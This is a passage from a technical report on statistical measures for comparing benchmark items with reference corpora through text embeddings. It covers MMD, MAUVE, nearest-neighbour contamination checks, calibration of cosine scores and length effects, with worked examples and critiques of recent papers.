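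### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) builds in those within-collection averages. It needs a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two vectors. Let x and x′ be random benchmark items, and y and y′ random reference texts. With E for an average over random draws,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2\,E[k(x,y)]$$

The linear kernel is simply the dot product. In that case MMD is the straight-line distance between the centroids, as we can see by expanding the square:

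$$\|\bar u-\bar v\|^2 = \bar u\cdot\bar u+\bar v\cdot\bar v-2\,\bar u\cdot\bar v = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,i'}u_i\cdot u_{i'}+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,j'}v_j\cdot v_{j'}-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}u_i\cdot v_j$$

MMD² is the mean similarity within Q, plus the mean similarity within P, minus twice the mean similarity between them. In the example it is 0.50 + 1.00 − 2 × 0.707 = 0.086. The centroids point in the same direction but have different lengths, 0.707 and 1. MMD includes this difference in length, which the centroid cosine ignores.

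The sums above include the similarity of each text with itself, which is always 1. In small samples, this pushes MMD² upwards even if both samples come from the same distribution. A common correction leaves out these self-pairs, which can make the estimate slightly negative. Whether 0.086 is large depends on how much MMD² varies by chance.

With the linear kernel, MMD compares only the centroids, so it misses any difference that leaves them in place. Suppose half the benchmark is at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), while half the reference is at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1). Both centroids are at (0, 0), so the linear MMD is zero, although no benchmark item has a positive cosine with any reference text. A Gaussian kernel avoids this problem:

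$$k(u,v)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With σ = 1, MMD² for these two collections is 0.40. In principle, the Gaussian version is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But it requires choosing σ, the distance at which two texts stop counting as neighbours. If σ is tiny, every text resembles only itself, and if it is huge, the kernel behaves much like the linear one. A common choice is the median distance between texts.

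### Nearest neighbours

All the measures so far are averages over whole collections, so they barely change when a single test item leaks into the reference corpus. If we replace one of the 100,000 reference texts in the earlier example with an exact copy of one of the 1,000 benchmark items, the mean pairwise cosine changes by at most 2/100,000, or 0.00002, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1. The centroids hardly move either.

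To find the copy, we have to look at each item's nearest neighbour, the reference text with which it has the highest cosine. If the copied item's highest cosine was 0.60 before the copy was added, it is now 1.00. Averaging the 1,000 maxima would hide the copy again, because the average rises by only 0.0004. Sorting the items by their highest cosine instead puts the copied item at the top. An item with a high score below 1 may be a reworded copy or just another question on the same subject, and someone has to read the pair to find out.

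A compromise is to average each item's similarity to its k nearest neighbours. In *GRAD*, Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write worked examples for other models. To measure how far various test sets were from their training data, a collection of mathematics word problems, they averaged each test question's cosine similarity to the two most similar training problems, then averaged the results over the test set. They chose two because the retrieval system they compared their model with fetches two examples for each question.

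GSM8K scored highest at 0.69, as expected, since the training collection includes GSM8K's own training problems. A set of basic mathematics questions from DeepMind scored 0.52, the science questions of ARC-Challenge 0.34, and a machine learning section of MMLU 0.22, which is the order one would expect from their subjects. At the low end, however, the nearest text may have little to do with the question. For a question about the periodic table, the retrieval system of Gabouj and colleagues returned a puzzle about painted pebbles and another about broken eggs, because those were the closest texts it had.

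The value of k controls how much a single match counts. In the leaked-item example, the copy's cosine of 1.00 and a next-best match of 0.60 average to 0.80 with k = 2. With k = 10 and all the other neighbours at 0.60, the average is 0.64. If k includes the entire reference corpus, the average is the mean pairwise cosine. A larger k gives a more stable measure of whether the reference has plenty of related material, while k = 1 is better for finding copies. Repeated texts in the reference can blur this distinction, because if the closest match appears twice, it fills both of the top two places. Gabouj and colleagues removed repeated questions from their collection first, reducing it from about 9,700 problems to 8,081.

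Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on the size of the reference corpus. Adding texts to the corpus can raise an item's similarity to its nearest neighbour but never lower it, so a benchmark will tend to look closer to a larger corpus.

The average best match also depends on which collection the search starts from. Suppose a benchmark contains only arithmetic, at (1, 0), while half of users' prompts are arithmetic and half are geography, at (0, 1). Every benchmark item has a perfect match among the prompts, so the average starting from the benchmark is 1.00. Only half the prompts have a perfect match in the benchmark, and the rest have a best match of 0, so the average starting from the prompts is 0.50. Someone looking for leaked items should start from the benchmark and search the training data, while someone checking whether the benchmark covers real use should start from the prompts.

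### MAUVE

Another approach is to sort the texts into groups and compare how often each group occurs in the two collections. Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE, which works this way, in 2021 to judge how closely machine-written text resembles human writing. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses it instead to compare sets of prompts.

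The procedure first pools the embeddings of both collections and sorts them into clusters. It then counts what share of the benchmark and what share of the reference fall into each cluster, so that Q and P become two short lists of proportions. To avoid the infinite KL divergence that a zero count causes, MAUVE compares both lists with mixtures of the two:

$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q, \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

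For each λ, the procedure computes KL(Q‖R_λ) and KL(P‖R_λ) using natural logarithms, then converts each divergence d to exp(−c·d), where c is usually 5. The converted value is 1 when there is no divergence and falls towards 0 as divergence grows. As λ varies, the pair of values traces a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. Because the curve uses both divergences, the score falls if either the benchmark or the reference has material that the other lacks.

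A MAUVE score of 1 means that both collections are spread across the clusters in the same proportions. If they share no clusters, the score with c = 5 is about 0.004. In the earlier example, the benchmark has 80% short questions and 20% questions about long documents, while users send 30% short questions and 70% about long documents. If each kind of question forms one cluster, the score is about 0.55.

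The score depends on how the texts are clustered. In the arithmetic-and-geography example, three clusters would separate all three kinds of text and give 0.004, while a single cluster would give 1. The score misses differences within a cluster, so if a benchmark's geography questions are all about capitals and users mostly want help with travel routes, a broad "geography" cluster will hide the mismatch. With too many clusters, each holds only a few texts and the proportions differ by chance.

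Seegmiller and Preum embedded each prompt by averaging the final-layer activations of the language model they were testing, to avoid introducing the biases of a separate encoder. This suits their purpose, but it makes the distance between the same two sets of prompts depend on which model is under test. Random samples from a single log of prompts scored 0.96 on average, so even a perfect match may score slightly below 1.

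### The Δ-score

MAUVE compares how common each kind of text is in the two collections, while the Δ-score measures how typical the benchmark's items are of the reference corpus. Seegmiller and Preum (2023) introduced the score as Q in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings* and renamed it Δ in later work. This report uses Δ because Q already stands for the benchmark.

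The starting point is the depth of a text, which is high for texts near the middle of a collection and low for outliers. With cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), the depth of a text x in the reference corpus is 2 minus its average distance from the reference texts. For vectors of length 1 this simplifies:

$$D(x,P) = 2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\,(1-x\cdot v_j) = 1+x\cdot\bar v$$

The next step is to draw a random reference text X and a random benchmark item Y and check which is deeper in the reference corpus:

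$$\Delta = \Pr\big[\,D(X,P)\le D(Y,P)\,\big]$$

When Δ is 0.5, a benchmark item is as likely as not to be more typical of the reference corpus than a reference text is. When Δ is 0, every reference text is more typical than any benchmark item. In the arithmetic-and-geography example, Δ is 0 because the reference texts have a depth of 2 and the benchmark items have a depth of 1.707.

The 2026 paper gives the range as 0 to 0.5, but the definition allows values up to 1. If we swap the two collections in the example, so that depth is measured relative to the benchmark, the benchmark's items have a depth of 1.5, because each resembles only half of the others. The mixed questions have a depth of 1.707, and Δ is 1. A value well above 0.5 means that the benchmark's items cluster in the middle of the reference corpus. This could easily happen if someone wrote a benchmark by imitating the most ordinary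 user prompts and leaving out the odd ones.

Matching distributions give a Δ of 0.5, but different distributions can too. For example, Δ would be 0.5 if half the benchmark items were more typical than any reference text and the other half were less typical than any reference text. The simplified formula also shows that depth under cosine distance depends only on how closely a text aligns with the reference centroid, so two unrelated items can have the same depth.

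To see how many texts the measure needs, Seegmiller and Preum compared 5,000 texts from a human-written dataset with 5,000 from a synthetic dataset modeled on it. Δ was 0.41, so a random synthetic text was more typical of the human-written set than a random human-written text 41% of the time. They then drew 500 texts from each set twenty times. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.009, and they recommend a sample size of 500. They sample partly because comparing every pair of texts in a large corpus takes a lot of computation. With cosine distance, one can avoid these pairwise comparisons by computing the centroid once and taking one dot product per text.

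Depth also helps in choosing which texts to read. In the 2026 paper, Seegmiller and Preum sampled earlier prompts from the deepest 10% of the earlier set, and later prompts from the 10% that were least typical of the earlier set, then read them in pairs. They found that the later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions, which they could not have learned from a number alone.

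### The classifier two-sample test

If two collections differ, a classifier may be able to learn the difference. In a classifier two-sample test, a researcher mixes equal numbers of benchmark items and reference texts, sets some of the mixture aside, and trains a classifier on the rest to predict which collection each text came from, given its embedding. The test result is the classifier's accuracy on the texts set aside. Seegmiller and Preum note that researchers have used such tests to study shifts in the training data of machine learning systems.

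Accuracy of 50% means that the classifier did no better than a coin toss, and 100% means that it could always tell the collections apart. The best accuracy possible has a simple formula when the texts fall into distinct kinds, with shares q_i in the benchmark and p_i in the reference:

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac12+\frac14\sum_i |q_i-p_i|$$

In the example where 80% of benchmark questions and 30% of users' questions are short, the classifier does best by labeling every short question "benchmark" and every long one "reference". It is then right for 80% of the benchmark and 70% of the reference, which gives an average accuracy of 75%. In the arithmetic-and-geography example, it can reach 100% by adding the two coordinates, because the sum is 1 for every benchmark item and 1.41 for every reference text.

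Because the test doesn't require choosing which kind of difference to look for, it can detect unexpected differences, but also trivial ones. If every benchmark item ends with "Answer with a single letter" and no user's prompt does, the classifier may be almost perfect even though the questions are similar. Rerunning the test without that instruction would show how much it contributed to the accuracy. Accuracy near 50% may mean that the two collections are similar, but a weak classifier or too little training data could also explain it. Variants of one question should all go in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier can succeed by recognising questions it has already seen.

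*Dive into Deep Learning* uses the same kind of classifier to estimate weights for correcting covariate shift. If the classifier's accuracy is close to 100%, that correction may also be unreliable, because few benchmark items look like real prompts and those few would get almost all the weight.

### Resampling to match sizes

Benchmarks vary greatly in size, which can distort a comparison because a small sample gives a noisier summary of its contents than a large one. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) measured three kinds of overlap among 89 benchmarks, including similarity of meaning, and used resampling to deal with the differences in size.

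For each pair of benchmarks, they draw as many questions from the larger one as the smaller one contains. They join the questions from each side into one long string, run each string through an encoder, and take the cosine of the two vectors. They repeat this 1,000 times and average the cosines. The main text describes drawing new questions from both benchmarks each time, but the algorithm in the appendix takes the whole smaller benchmark once and resamples only the larger, without replacement.

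Joining a benchmark's questions into one string can discard most of them, because the algorithm cuts each string to the encoder's maximum length. MPNet, the encoder Wu and colleagues give as an example, reads at most 512 tokens, and all-mpnet-base-v2, a version widely used for sentence embeddings, stops at 384 by default. If the smaller benchmark has 100 questions of 50 tokens each, the joined string is 5,000 tokens long. An encoder with the 384-token limit would read under 8% of it, or seven questions and part of an eighth. An encoder with the 512-token limit would read about ten questions.

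This largely defeats the purpose of matching the sizes, because both strings end up the same length whether the benchmarks have 100 questions or 1,000. In the appendix's version, the repetition helps only the larger benchmark. Its 1,000 random draws put different questions first, while the smaller benchmark's string never changes, so its first few questions always represent the whole benchmark. If those questions happen to be on one topic, resampling will not correct the result.

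Wu and colleagues found similarities mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, whether or not the two benchmarks belonged to the same category. They conclude that embeddings capture what questions appear to be about rather than the abilities that the questions test. That may well be right, but comparing the first few questions is weak evidence for it.

A better procedure would encode each question separately and resample the vectors. The encoder would then process every question that fits within its limit, and each of the 1,000 draws would require only an average and a dot product. The spread of the 1,000 values would also be worth reporting because it shows how much the result depends on which questions were drawn.

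Encoding texts separately does not help when a single text is too long for the encoder. The average prompt on OpenRouter had over 6,000 tokens, and an encoder that stops at 384 would process about 6% of it. Software often puts a standing instruction at the start of a prompt, so the embedding might represent the instruction and none of the user's request. Before comparing a benchmark with real prompts, it is worth checking what share of each collection's tokens the encoder processes.

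### Two-dimensional maps

Papers often plot embeddings in two dimensions, with each text as a dot. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two loses information, and which information is kept depends on the method.

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes a flat map of the vectors by projecting them onto the two directions in which they vary most. The projection can shrink distances but never stretch them, so groups that are far apart on the map are also far apart in the full space. Groups that overlap on the map may still be separate in the dimensions it leaves out. In *CondRelBench*, Anuyah, Dong and colleagues (2026) made such a map for a benchmark built from synthetic paragraphs, biomedical papers and Reddit posts. They wanted the three sources to differ so that a model trained on one could be properly tested on the others. The sources occupied visibly different regions of the map. To support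 this, the researchers measured the distances between centroids and the MMD, and shuffled the source labels to see how large a distance would arise by chance.

t-SNE and UMAP prioritise keeping neighbours together. t-SNE converts each text's distances to the others into probabilities that they are its neighbours, then arranges the dots to match those probabilities as closely as it can. UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network. Both are good at revealing outliers worth reading and tight groups, such as items written from one template. The gap between groups is a poor guide to how different they are, as is a group's area to how varied its texts are. The picture can also change with the settings and the random starting point, and some settings produce apparent clusters from data that has none.

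Liu, An and colleagues used t-SNE maps to argue that the problems in their general reasoning benchmark, *General365* (2026), are more diverse than those in two older benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and its successor BBEH. General365's problems are spread fairly evenly across its map, while those in the other two form dense, isolated clumps. The clumps are reasonable evidence of repetitive questions, but the even spread is much weaker evidence of broad coverage, because each benchmark has its own map, with coordinates rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A benchmark made up entirely of varied arithmetic problems could fill its map just as evenly. Comparing coverage would require embedding all three benchmarks together and plotting them on one map.

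Besides mapping the problems, Liu and colleagues found each one's nearest neighbour in embedding space and had Gemini 3 Pro rate how similar the reasoning in the two solutions was, from 0 to 5. The mean was 2.16 for General365, 4.71 for BBH and 4.80 for BBEH. Some of the gap may be due to size, since BBH has 6,511 problems and General365 has 1,460 including variants, and a larger set offers closer neighbours. A difference this wide is still more persuasive than the maps.

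### Choosing a measure

The last column of the table gives each measure's result for the arithmetic-and-geography example.

| Measure | Question it suits | Value if the distributions match | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid cosine | Are the collections about the same subjects on average? | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Mean pairwise cosine | How similar are a random item and a random reference text? | The mean similarity within either collection | 0.71 |
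| Nearest neighbour, starting from each item | Does the reference contain a copy of this item? | Depends on the size of the reference | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbour, starting from each reference text | Which real prompts have no counterpart in the benchmark? | Depends on the size of the benchmark | 0.71 |
| Mean of the top k neighbours | Does the reference contain several texts like this item? | Depends on k and the size of the reference | 0.71 |
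| MMD², linear kernel | Do the centroids differ in direction or length? | 0 | 0.086 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel | Do the distributions differ in any respect, including spread? | 0 | 0.19 (σ = 1) |
| MAUVE | Do the same kinds of text occur in the same proportions? | 1 | 0.004 (three clusters) |
| Δ-score | Are the items as typical of the reference as its own texts are? | 0.5 | 0 |
| Classifier two-sample test | Does anything in the embeddings give away the source of a text? | 50% accuracy | 100% accuracy |
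| Two-dimensional map | Which groups and outliers should someone read? | The dots intermingle | Three separate points |

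## When is a similarity score high or low?

In the arithmetic-and-geography example, unrelated texts had a cosine of 0, so a cosine of 0.71 was easy to interpret. Real encoders don't give unrelated texts a fixed score of 0. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested six widely used encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 with three of the encoders, 0.63 with a fourth, and only about 0.2 with e5-base and gte-base. Of all the pairs, 24.5% had a human rating of 0.8 or more, but a program that treated any cosine of 0.8 or more as a match would accept 17.5% of them with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base.

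### Crowded embeddings

Trained encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow part of the space, and how narrow depends on the training. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would have cosines close to 0, typically within about 0.04 for vectors of 768 numbers. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) embedded the same sentences, taken from scientific papers and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, with three encoders. The average cosine between sentences was about 0.8 with e5-large, 0.4 with bge-large and 0.2 with all-mpnet.

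Crowding doesn't necessarily make an encoder worse. With e5-base, 82.6% of Tacheny's pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8, yet its ranking of pairs by similarity was the closest to people's among the six encoders. Two encoders can put pairs in much the same order, but a cosine of 0.8 from one doesn't mean the same degree of similarity as 0.8 from the other, just as 40°C is not the same temperature as 40°F.

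Tacheny converted cosines to the human rating scale by fitting, for each encoder, an increasing curve that maps a cosine to the average human rating of pairs with that cosine. Before the conversion, 29% to 73% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8 had a human rating that high, depending on the encoder. After it, 79% to 86% did. But the converted scores were too low on two other datasets, whose annotators had followed different instructions for rating how related the sentences were. The conversion also applies to pairs of sentences, and it is much harder for people to rate the similarity of two whole corpora.

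### The GLAN-QnA-KR audit

A raw cosine similarity is easy to misread, as a search for leaked test items shows. *GLAN-QnA-KR* (Kim, 2026) describes 303,581 Korean questions and answers that a language model wrote as training data for other models. To check whether the data contained reworded test questions, Kim sampled 20,000 of its questions and, for each item in seven Korean test sets, found the closest sampled question using the encoder multilingual-e5-base.

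In HAE-RAE-Bench, 38.0% of the items had a match with a cosine of at least 0.85, which sounds alarming. However, the median best match in that test set was 0.844, so the threshold was barely above the score of a typical item. Across the seven test sets the medians ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, and the share of items at or above 0.85 ranged from 2.0% to 38.0%. Kim attributes these high medians to the encoder's baseline similarity for unrelated Korean text and concludes that 0.85 is no evidence of contamination. Only one item reached 0.90, at 0.901, and none reached 0.95. (The text treats 0.90 as the meaningful threshold, while a table caption gives 0.95.)

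That reading is reasonable, but Kim's audit did not test it by scoring texts known to be unrelated to the test items, or reworded copies of the items. Planting a few dozen paraphrased test questions among the 20,000 would have shown whether a paraphrase usually scores 0.88 or 0.96 with this encoder, and so whether either threshold would catch it.

The sample is also only 6.6% of the collection, so if a test item had one copy in the collection, the sample would miss it 93% of the time. If 100 test items had one copy each, the sample would contain about seven of those copies. The audit is therefore better evidence against widespread copying than against a few leaked questions.

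### Shared subjects

Texts about the same subject have higher cosine similarity even when their authors have little else in common. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) studied 6.06 million comments from two political forums on Reddit. Comments from the same discussion thread were about twice as similar as unrelated ones. In weeks of major political news, comments from different threads also became more similar because people were discussing the same thing, not because they were writing in the same way. The similarity that remained after removing the week's main topic did not rise.

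This can hide the difference a researcher wants to measure. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models as simulated users. Each model received the goal of a real conversation and tried to pursue it as a user would, so the real and simulated conversations had the same subjects. When the researchers embedded the raw conversations, every simulator appeared close to real users. The differences were much larger when they instead embedded a language model's descriptions of how each user behaved, such as how they made requests and gave feedback. Real users were often terse and issued orders, while one of the best simulators tended to offer thanks and pleasantries.

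Differences in subject matter should affect the similarity score if the question is whether a benchmark covers the subjects that users ask about. If the question is whether benchmark items are phrased like real prompts, the fairest comparison is between items and prompts on the same subject.

### How length changes an embedding

Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the commenters and threads were the same at every length. With the DeBERTa encoder, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, and with all-mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. Shortening the prompts in a log of long prompts could therefore change its similarity score with a benchmark of one-line questions.

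Researchers call this effect length-induced embedding collapse. Averaging offers a simple explanation. Suppose that a text's vector is the average of the vectors of k sentences, which we draw at random from a corpus where two sentences have an average cosine of s. The average dot product between two such texts is still s, but their squared length shrinks from 1 to about s + (1 − s)/k, because the sentences partly cancel. The cosine between the texts is then roughly

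$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)/k}$$

With s = 0.2, this gives a similarity of 0.20 for single sentences, 0.56 for texts of five sentences and 0.71 for texts of ten. The score rises even though the sentences are no more alike, because what is particular to each sentence averages out and what they all share remains.

In this account the sentences have to vary, and Gao and colleagues argue that variety is the real cause of the collapse, rather than length. They prove that if k sentence vectors have an average cosine distance of C from one another, the average cosine between the pooled vector and its own sentences is

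$$\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C}$$

For ten sentences at right angles to one another (C = 1) this is 0.32, and for ten identical sentences it is 1. They also tested real encoders on texts made by joining ten sentences from scientific papers, some consecutive and others taken from all over the corpus. The more varied the sentences, the further the text's embedding lay from them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This wasn't due to the number of sentences, which was always ten.

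Truncating comments doesn't show whether length or range of subjects affects the score, because the first 150 words of a comment usually cover more subjects than the first ten. Matching lengths may therefore not be enough when comparing corpora. A 150-word mathematics problem and a 150-word list of errands could still score differently because the problem has a single subject.

### Separating length from meaning

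The simplest remedy is to cut every text to the same number of words. This discards everything after the cutoff, which can be a serious problem for a benchmark whose items start with a passage and end with the question.

Matching texts by length keeps them whole. Liu and Shu sorted comments into five length bands, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, computed the similarity within each band and averaged the five results. They used the same bands to compare left-wing and right-wing users. In one forum, the squared distance between the two groups' centroids (the linear-kernel MMD²) fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022. Differences in length alone would have produced less than 0.001, so most of the fall must have another cause. The same procedure would work for a benchmark and a prompt log if both have enough texts in each band. If all the long texts are in the log, they cannot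 be matched, and it is better to report that than to average over it.

A placebo test estimates how much of a result is due to length. It replaces each text with a random one of about the same length from the pooled data, then repeats the measurement. Fengming Liu had reported that right-wing users' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend, while left-wing users' comments changed much less. In the new sample, the difference between the groups was 0.0089, and the placebo test produced a difference of 0.0072, or 81% of that. Right-wing users' comments in one forum had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and the similarity score had changed along with their length. Among comments in the same length band, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

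Another common remedy for crowding is to subtract the average vector from every embedding and rescale the results to length 1, but this can make matters worse. Liu and Shu tried it on stories from an experiment in which some writers had received an idea from an AI system. With all three encoders, the stories by these writers were more alike than the others, but after the correction they appeared less alike. A typical story's vector is close to the average, so the subtraction leaves little of it, and rescaling magnifies the remainder, much of which is noise. Linear-kernel MMD doesn't need this correction, because subtracting the same vector from both collections leaves the distance between their centroids unchanged.

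### Comparing real text with real text

Comparing random samples of the reference corpus with the rest of it, as suggested earlier for word frequencies, also shows what score to expect from a match when using embeddings. Random samples from one prompt log had an average MAUVE score of 0.96, so a benchmark that scored 0.95 against that log would be a very good match.

Almost any benchmark will match a corpus less closely than the corpus matches itself, but so will other real text. A standard that is easier to meet is the distance between two groups of real users. For each of 5,000 real conversations about coding, Mehri and colleagues found another real conversation with a similar goal. They sorted descriptions of the users' behaviour into 500 clusters and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two collections from an equal mixture of both. The divergence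 between the two sets of real users, the baseline, was 0.028. The simulators' divergences from real users ranged from 0.246 to 0.608, so even the lowest was about nine times the baseline. For writing tasks, the baseline was 0.020 and the simulators scored between 0.411 and 0.660.

Without the baseline, 0.246 could have seemed small. For a benchmark, a similar baseline could be the distance between prompt logs from two platforms, or from two different months. The test would then be whether the benchmark is further from either log than the logs are from each other.

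Some corpora are also much more varied than others, which changes what counts as a high score. CondRelBench is built from synthetic paragraphs, biomedical papers and Reddit posts. Anuyah and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between each source's texts and their centroid, which was 0.287 for the synthetic paragraphs, 0.363 for the papers and 0.476 for the posts. For vectors of length 1, the mean pairwise cosine is the square of 1 minus this distance, or about 0.51, 0.41 and 0.27 respectively. Another dataset with a mean cosine of 0.35 with both the papers and the posts would be less similar to the papers than they are to one another, but more similar to the posts than they are to one another.

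### Mixtures in known proportions

Random splits show what score to expect when two corpora match, but they don't test whether a measure responds sensibly as corpora become less similar. Kilgarriff tested this early on with mixtures of texts from different sources. *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (Kour, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to measures that use embeddings.

One test of similarity measures used two datasets, such as online banking queries and general requests to a digital assistant, to build 12 mixtures of 100 texts each. The first mixture came entirely from one dataset and the last entirely from the other, with the proportions changing in equal steps in between. No text appeared in more than one mixture, so a measure couldn't succeed by counting shared items. Nobody knows the true distance between two mixtures, but some comparisons have an obvious answer. The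 third and fourth mixtures, for instance, should be closer to each other than the second and sixth. The 12 mixtures allow 6,053 such comparisons. A measure's accuracy is the share it gets right, and guessing would get about half.

| Measure | Assistant requests and banking queries | Flight queries and Yahoo questions |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 89% | 98% |
| Chi-squared on word counts | 85% | 94% |
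| Fréchet distance between embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Density and coverage | 86% | 60% |
| Classifier | 70% | 83% |
| Nearest neighbours, averaged over both directions | 71% | 59% |

The Fréchet distance fits a normal distribution to each set of embeddings and compares the distributions. Density and coverage measure to what extent each collection falls within the other's neighbourhoods. MAUVE did best on both pairs of datasets, but the older measure Kilgarriff preferred, which counts words instead of using embeddings, came close. People who ask about flights use different words from people who ask general questions on Yahoo, so counting words is enough to tell these datasets apart. A mixture of original and paraphrased questions would be a much harder test for a word count.

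The ranking is also a few years old and is based on narrow evidence. Kour and colleagues used one sentence encoder and short English texts, and 100 texts are very few for training a classifier. Most of the measures needed about 1,000 texts to settle near their final value, although several could order the mixtures correctly with far fewer.

Mixtures can also make a score easier to interpret. Suppose we replace a fraction w of a prompt log with medical abstracts. The log's centroid moves a fraction w of the way towards the centroid of the abstracts, so the mixture's linear-kernel MMD from the original log is w times the MMD between the log and the abstracts. If MMD² is 0.040 between the log and the abstracts and 0.010 between the log and a benchmark, the mixture with the same score as the benchmark has w = √(0.010/0.040) = 0.5. The benchmark is therefore as far from the log as a version of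 the log with half its prompts replaced by medical abstracts. For measures without such a simple formula, one can build the mixtures and see which has the same score as the benchmark.

### Detectable differences and large differences

A permutation test checks whether a distance is larger than chance would produce. It pools the texts from both collections, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the distance. After N shuffles, of which b gave a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

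$$p=\frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

The 1s count the real arrangement as one of the possibilities. Leaving them out understates p by about 1/N, an error that *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) describes as common in genomics. Without them, p is exactly zero when no shuffle matches the real distance, and it stays zero however many tests one corrects for.

With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of shuffles. Anuyah and colleagues used the test to compare each pair of sources in CondRelBench by MMD, and all three comparisons had a corrected p-value of 0.002997. With 1,000 shuffles, the minimum is 1/1,001. The Holm correction for three tests multiplies the smallest p-value by three, and the other corrected p-values can't be lower than the result. So three p-values at the minimum all become 3/1,001, or 0.002997.

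Anuyah and colleagues don't give the number of shuffles, but the match is hard to explain unless they used 1,000. It means that none of those shuffles separated any pair of sources as well as the real labels did. The sources certainly differ, but the p-value would be the same whether the papers were slightly different from the Reddit posts or had nothing in common with them, and 10,000 shuffles could have lowered it to 0.0003 on the same data. The MMD values would show which sources are furthest apart, but the paper doesn't report them.

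The number of texts matters even more than the number of shuffles. If a corpus has a mean pairwise cosine of 0.4, two random samples of n texts each will differ by chance, with an average linear-kernel MMD² of about 1.2/n. That is 0.012 for samples of 100 and 0.00012 for samples of 10,000. A true difference of 0.002 between a benchmark and a prompt log could easily go unnoticed with 100 texts on each side but would be unmistakable with 10,000, even though it may be too small to matter.

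A classifier can also detect differences too well to be useful for ranking them. Mehri and colleagues found that a simple classifier distinguished real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy for every simulator they tested. Those accuracies leave little room to show how much closer some simulators were to real users than others, although they did correlate with the divergences.

### Ranking benchmarks by cosine

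Most of the similarities that Wu and colleagues found among 89 benchmarks were between 0.1 and 0.4, while every pair of datasets in *MTEB-French* scored at least 0.89. We can't tell from these scores whether the French datasets are more alike, because the two groups of researchers used different encoders and combined the texts in different ways.

It is also unclear whether 0.4 is high. Wu and colleagues set each benchmark's similarity to itself to 1 without measuring it. Comparing two random halves of one benchmark by the same procedure would have shown how high a real match scores, and that score might be well below 1. Liu and Shu found that random pairs of texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.11 on Reddit and 0.02 on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They used all-mpnet, a relative of the encoder that Wu and colleagues give as an example. Benchmarks with a similarity of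 0.1 may therefore be no more alike than two random texts from Reddit.

Scores in a narrow range can still give a useful ranking if the gaps between them are larger than the noise. For example, e5-base put sentence pairs in a sensible order even though it scored most of them above 0.8. Suppose that benchmark A has a similarity of 0.31 with a prompt log, benchmark B has 0.28, and we redraw the questions and prompts 1,000 times. If A scores higher in 980 of the redraws, the order is fairly secure for that encoder, but if A scores higher in only 600, the two are effectively tied. The order should also stay the same with a different encoder. Even for pairs of sentences, any two of the encoders that Tacheny tested disagreed about which of two pairs was more similar in 8% to 15% of comparisons.

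## Do models score higher on benchmarks that resemble their training data?

The similarity hypothesis is that a language model does better on a task when the task's text resembles its training data. If this is true, part of a model's benchmark score may come from that resemblance, and the model may do worse on prompts that are less similar. Researchers had often used the hypothesis to explain why a model succeeded at one task and failed at another, but had mostly tested it on text that overlapped with the training data. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested it more broadly in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*.

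### One model, many tasks

The three models tested were trained on two large text collections, the Pile and C4. Pythia-6.9B was trained on the Pile, T5 v1.1 XL was trained on C4, and Flan-T5 XL is a version of T5 with further training on more than 1,800 tasks. All three are small and old by current standards.

The first experiment tested Pythia on the same task in different languages. Pythia classified each of 1,000 posts as coming from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. It did best on the English posts, whose token frequencies were closest by KL divergence to those of the Pile, which is mostly English. It did worse on machine translations of the posts into six other languages, and its score tended to fall gradually as more of each post was translated. There was a similar decline on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

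This supports the hypothesis, but only in a form that few would dispute. The six translations were all far from the Pile, and KL divergence was too coarse to rank them.

Yauney and colleagues then asked Pythia whether the author of each of the same posts had posted before or after noon. The text was almost exactly as close to the Pile as before, but Pythia did no better than guessing, even in English, because similarity to the Pile doesn't help if the text contains little evidence about the answer.

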